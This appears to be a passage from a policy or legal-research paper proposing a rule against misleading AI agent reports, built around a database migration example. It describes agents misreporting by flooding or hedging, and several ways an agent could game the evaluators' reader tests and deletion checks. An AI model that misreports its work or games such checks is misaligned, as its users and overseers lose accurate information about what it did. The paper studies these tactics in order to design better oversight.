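5. Judge the whole report by what a reasonable reader believes after reading it. She should understand the facts that matter to her decision about as well as if she had read a short, plain account. Following the other four instructions is no excuse if she does not.

The requirement to put corrections beside claims comes from cases such as *Blanchette*. Under it, the agent would have to mention the 400 records beside the word "complete," but an agent that made no summary claim and only listed sixty neutral facts would not violate it.

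The test for caveats is whether the agent would have written something different after a better result. "I did not check whether the addresses copied correctly" passes, and the manager also learns from it what to check. A developer could keep a standing notice under the text box, since that isn't part of the report, but the notice would not excuse anything in the report. The test also excludes some useful caveats. A new user might benefit from learning that about one in fifty of the agent's migrations loses records, but that caveat fails because the agent could truthfully write it after every migration. Developers could put such figures in the standing notice, where they would be much more useful than "may produce inaccurate information."

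The rule mentions a routine check because, if it covered only what the agent had recorded, an agent could avoid bad news by never counting the records. Counting the records before and after a migration is routine, so the rule would bar an agent that skipped the count from writing that some records "may" be missing. Evans and colleagues had a similar reason for not relying on honesty alone. Developers who reward a system both for saying convenient things and for believing what it says may teach it to believe convenient falsehoods.

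The draft rule forbids using caveats to excuse known falsehoods in AI reports. Judges still disagree about whether the safe harbor for forecasts allows this, but even if Horwich is right that it does, an agent's user has no reason to accept such an excuse. The draft refers to records instead of beliefs because people can inspect a log without having to decide whether an AI system knows anything.

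The instruction to judge the whole report resembles the FTC's approach and doesn't depend on intent. It therefore covers an agent that floods its reader because its training rewarded long reports, as well as one whose reasoning shows a plan to hide something. Evans and colleagues would hold either the developer or the person instructing the system responsible for a negligent falsehood, depending on who was mostly at fault. The same division would work here, so if a company instructs its agent to list every event in chronological order, the developer shouldn't be held responsible for what the company's customers miss.

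This last instruction also makes the rule less predictable. A developer can check whether a caveat is specific before releasing a model, but can't be sure how readers will react to it. The other four instructions give honest developers something definite to follow, and a report that follows them will rarely mislead badly.

### Questioning a reader afterward

Enforcing the rule requires finding out what readers believe, and the obvious way is a copy test like the FTC's. One group reads the agent's report, another reads a plain account written from the log, and both say whether they would erase the old database. If far more people in the first group would erase it, the agent's report is at fault.

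Human readers are too slow and expensive for millions of reports, so evaluators would have AI models read most of them and compare a sample of the models' answers with people's. *SpecEval* (2025) shows that much of the work can be automated. It turned developers' written standards into test cases and used language models to judge the responses of 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer, averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution. These models are old now. A judge that compares a response with a written standard may also pass the flooded report because it does disclose the loss, so the draft rule needs a judge that looks at the reader's answers.

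One way an agent could game this check is to learn which questions evaluators ask, answer those at the top of its report, and bury everything else. In database migrations, for example, it would always report the number of missing records prominently but might hide that it had exposed customers' passwords. Evaluators can reduce this risk by writing new questions from each log after the agent has finished its report.

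Testing reports on model readers creates another loophole. In Liu and Liu's experiments, models could quote the bad news when asked but did not always use it in their recommendations. If evaluators ask a model how many records are missing, the flooded report will probably pass, and the operations manager will still miss item 37. Asking the model for a decision is a better test. An agent might also write in a way that suits model readers but confuses people, and evaluators would discover this only by regularly comparing model readers with human ones.

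The simplest way to game this check is to warn every time. An agent that ends every report with "do not erase the old database" will always lead readers to the right decision when records are missing. But if records are missing in only 20 of 100 migrations, the other 80 warnings will be false alarms. Evaluators must therefore include successful migrations and count the readers who needlessly keep the old database, or the check will reward hedging.

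### Deleting what doesn't matter

The other check is aimed at flooding. Evaluators delete the text that has no bearing on the reader's decision, give the shortened report to new readers, and see whether their answers improve. Suppose only 12 of the 60 items in the flooded report matter to the manager. If she still takes in 10 items at random:

Full report: 10 ÷ 60 = about 17 percent chance of seeing the loss

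Shortened report: 10 ÷ 12 = about 83 percent

Her chance of seeing the loss rises by 67 percentage points, although the evaluators have added nothing. It is hard to call truthful text thorough when it leaves readers worse informed. If the answers stay the same, the report may be long for good reasons or have a different fault. The hedged report, for example, leaves out the loss, so deleting text from it would not help anyone.

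An honest report can also fail this check. Harmless filler alone weakened the effect of bad news on Liu and Liu's models, so almost any long document might improve when shortened. The check measures harm rather than motive, which suits a rule that doesn't require intent. But evaluators should allow for ordinary length by comparing the improvement with the improvement from shortening reports on migrations that had no embarrassing failures.

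Someone also has to decide what is immaterial, and an agent trying to get around the rule would focus on that decision. It could replace trivia with items that each matter slightly, such as 59 small formatting problems around the one serious loss, and evaluators would struggle to call those items immaterial. Liu and Liu's results with similar-sounding risk disclosures suggest that this would hide the loss effectively. The agent could also put the loss and a trivial detail in the same sentence, so that nobody could delete the detail without rewriting the report.

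Evaluators could remove items one at a time, without judging them in advance, and record how the answers change. That would take 60 extra tests for the flooded report, and it would miss items that distract readers only in combination. Evaluators could run fewer tests by having another model rewrite the report in a hundred words for the particular decision, then testing that version. But the rewriting model might leave out the loss, as the summaries did in Liu and Liu's experiments.

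An agent could pass both checks with a short, clear report that omits something the evaluators never thought to ask about. No test of the report alone would reveal the omission, so at least some evaluators have to read the log. For a long project, the log may be too large to read in full. The evaluators would then depend on another AI system to tell them what matters in it, and that system could flood or hedge too.

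### Does the rule require mind reading?

The main objection to the draft is that nobody can apply it without knowing what the reader cares about. The operations manager wants to know whether she can erase the old database. A colleague might read the same report to find out how long the migration took, because he pays for computing time by the hour. To avoid misleading either of them, the agent has to understand what each is trying to do and write accordingly. That comes close to intent alignment, the problem of building an AI system that tries to do what its user wants. On this argument, broad truthfulness is at least as hard as intent alignment, and developers who had solved intent alignment would have little use for a separate rule about reports.

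A related objection is that every output misleads someone about something. The manager who reads the plain report may conclude that the new database drops records at random, when it actually rejected a single phone format. The agent could add a sentence to correct this, but that might distract her from the instruction not to erase anything or give her another mistaken idea. A capable system could predict many of these misunderstandings, and a rule that forbade all of them would prevent it from writing anything. If the rule forbids only the important ones, someone has to decide which those are, and that again requires knowing what the reader cares about.

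Judges have dealt with the same difficulty for decades by using an objective reader, such as the reasonable shareholder in *TSC*. A rule for AI agents can do the same. Anyone deciding whether to erase an old database needs to know whether the new one is missing records. The agent can tell that the manager needs this information from general knowledge of migrations, without studying her in particular. Because a fact must be material, the rule also doesn't have to cover most stray misunderstandings. The manager's theory about random errors matters only if she would act on it.

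Enforcing the rule is also easier than building a system that never breaks it, because evaluators can examine the log and the readers' answers after the fact. They can see that most people who read the flooded report would erase the only copy of 400 records, even without a theory of what every reader wants. This advantage may not last. Evans and colleagues warn that evaluators need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging, and that AI systems will eventually understand some subjects better than any person does.

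Rules about form require even less knowledge of the reader. A simple program could look for events that an agent recorded in its log but described in its report with "may" or "could," and flag any caveat that appears word for word in the agent's last hundred reports. Neither check requires knowing anyone's goals. The requirement to put a correction beside the claim is only partly about form, since someone still has to judge which facts change the claim's meaning.

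Both replies have drawbacks. The objective-reader standard protects people with ordinary concerns but not others. If one of the 400 missing customers is the manager's most important client, "400 records" may not alarm her enough. A beginner may not realize that erasing the old database is irreversible. Securities law accepts such gaps because a company can't write a separate prospectus for each shareholder. An AI agent has less excuse because it can tailor its report to each reader.

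An agent may also know a lot about its reader. Suppose it has learned from earlier projects that this manager reads only the last paragraph. It could meet the objective standard by putting the loss in the first sentence and still keep her from seeing it. The draft could be amended to hold an agent to whatever it knows about its reader, but evaluators would then have to establish what it knows about her and what she wants, so the original objection would apply again.

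Tarsney gives another reason to be careful about borrowing standards from human law. People tolerate mild deception from each other partly because they are roughly equal in intelligence, which limits how much anyone can gain by it. Judges developed the "reasonable investor" standard for disputes between people. An AI system that is much better at persuasion might do serious harm while staying within limits that work well enough for company lawyers.

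Rules about form have a different weakness, because an agent can mislead in ways they don't cover. If training removes vague caveats but still rewards reassurance, the agent may turn to a cheerful tone or a flattering comparison. Readers may also become less careful if they know a system has passed a test for misleading reports. The rule could then make things worse overall if it mostly removed tricks readers already notice. This is possible, but it is not a strong reason to leave crude hedges alone, since a very crude one would have led the manager to erase the database.

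The objection also overstates what intent alignment would achieve. An aligned system does what its user wants, but the person it misleads is often someone else. The shopper, the investor and the voter all read text that an AI system wrote for another party. If the pump maker's managers asked a perfectly aligned system to put the news of the departing customer on page 214, it might do so.
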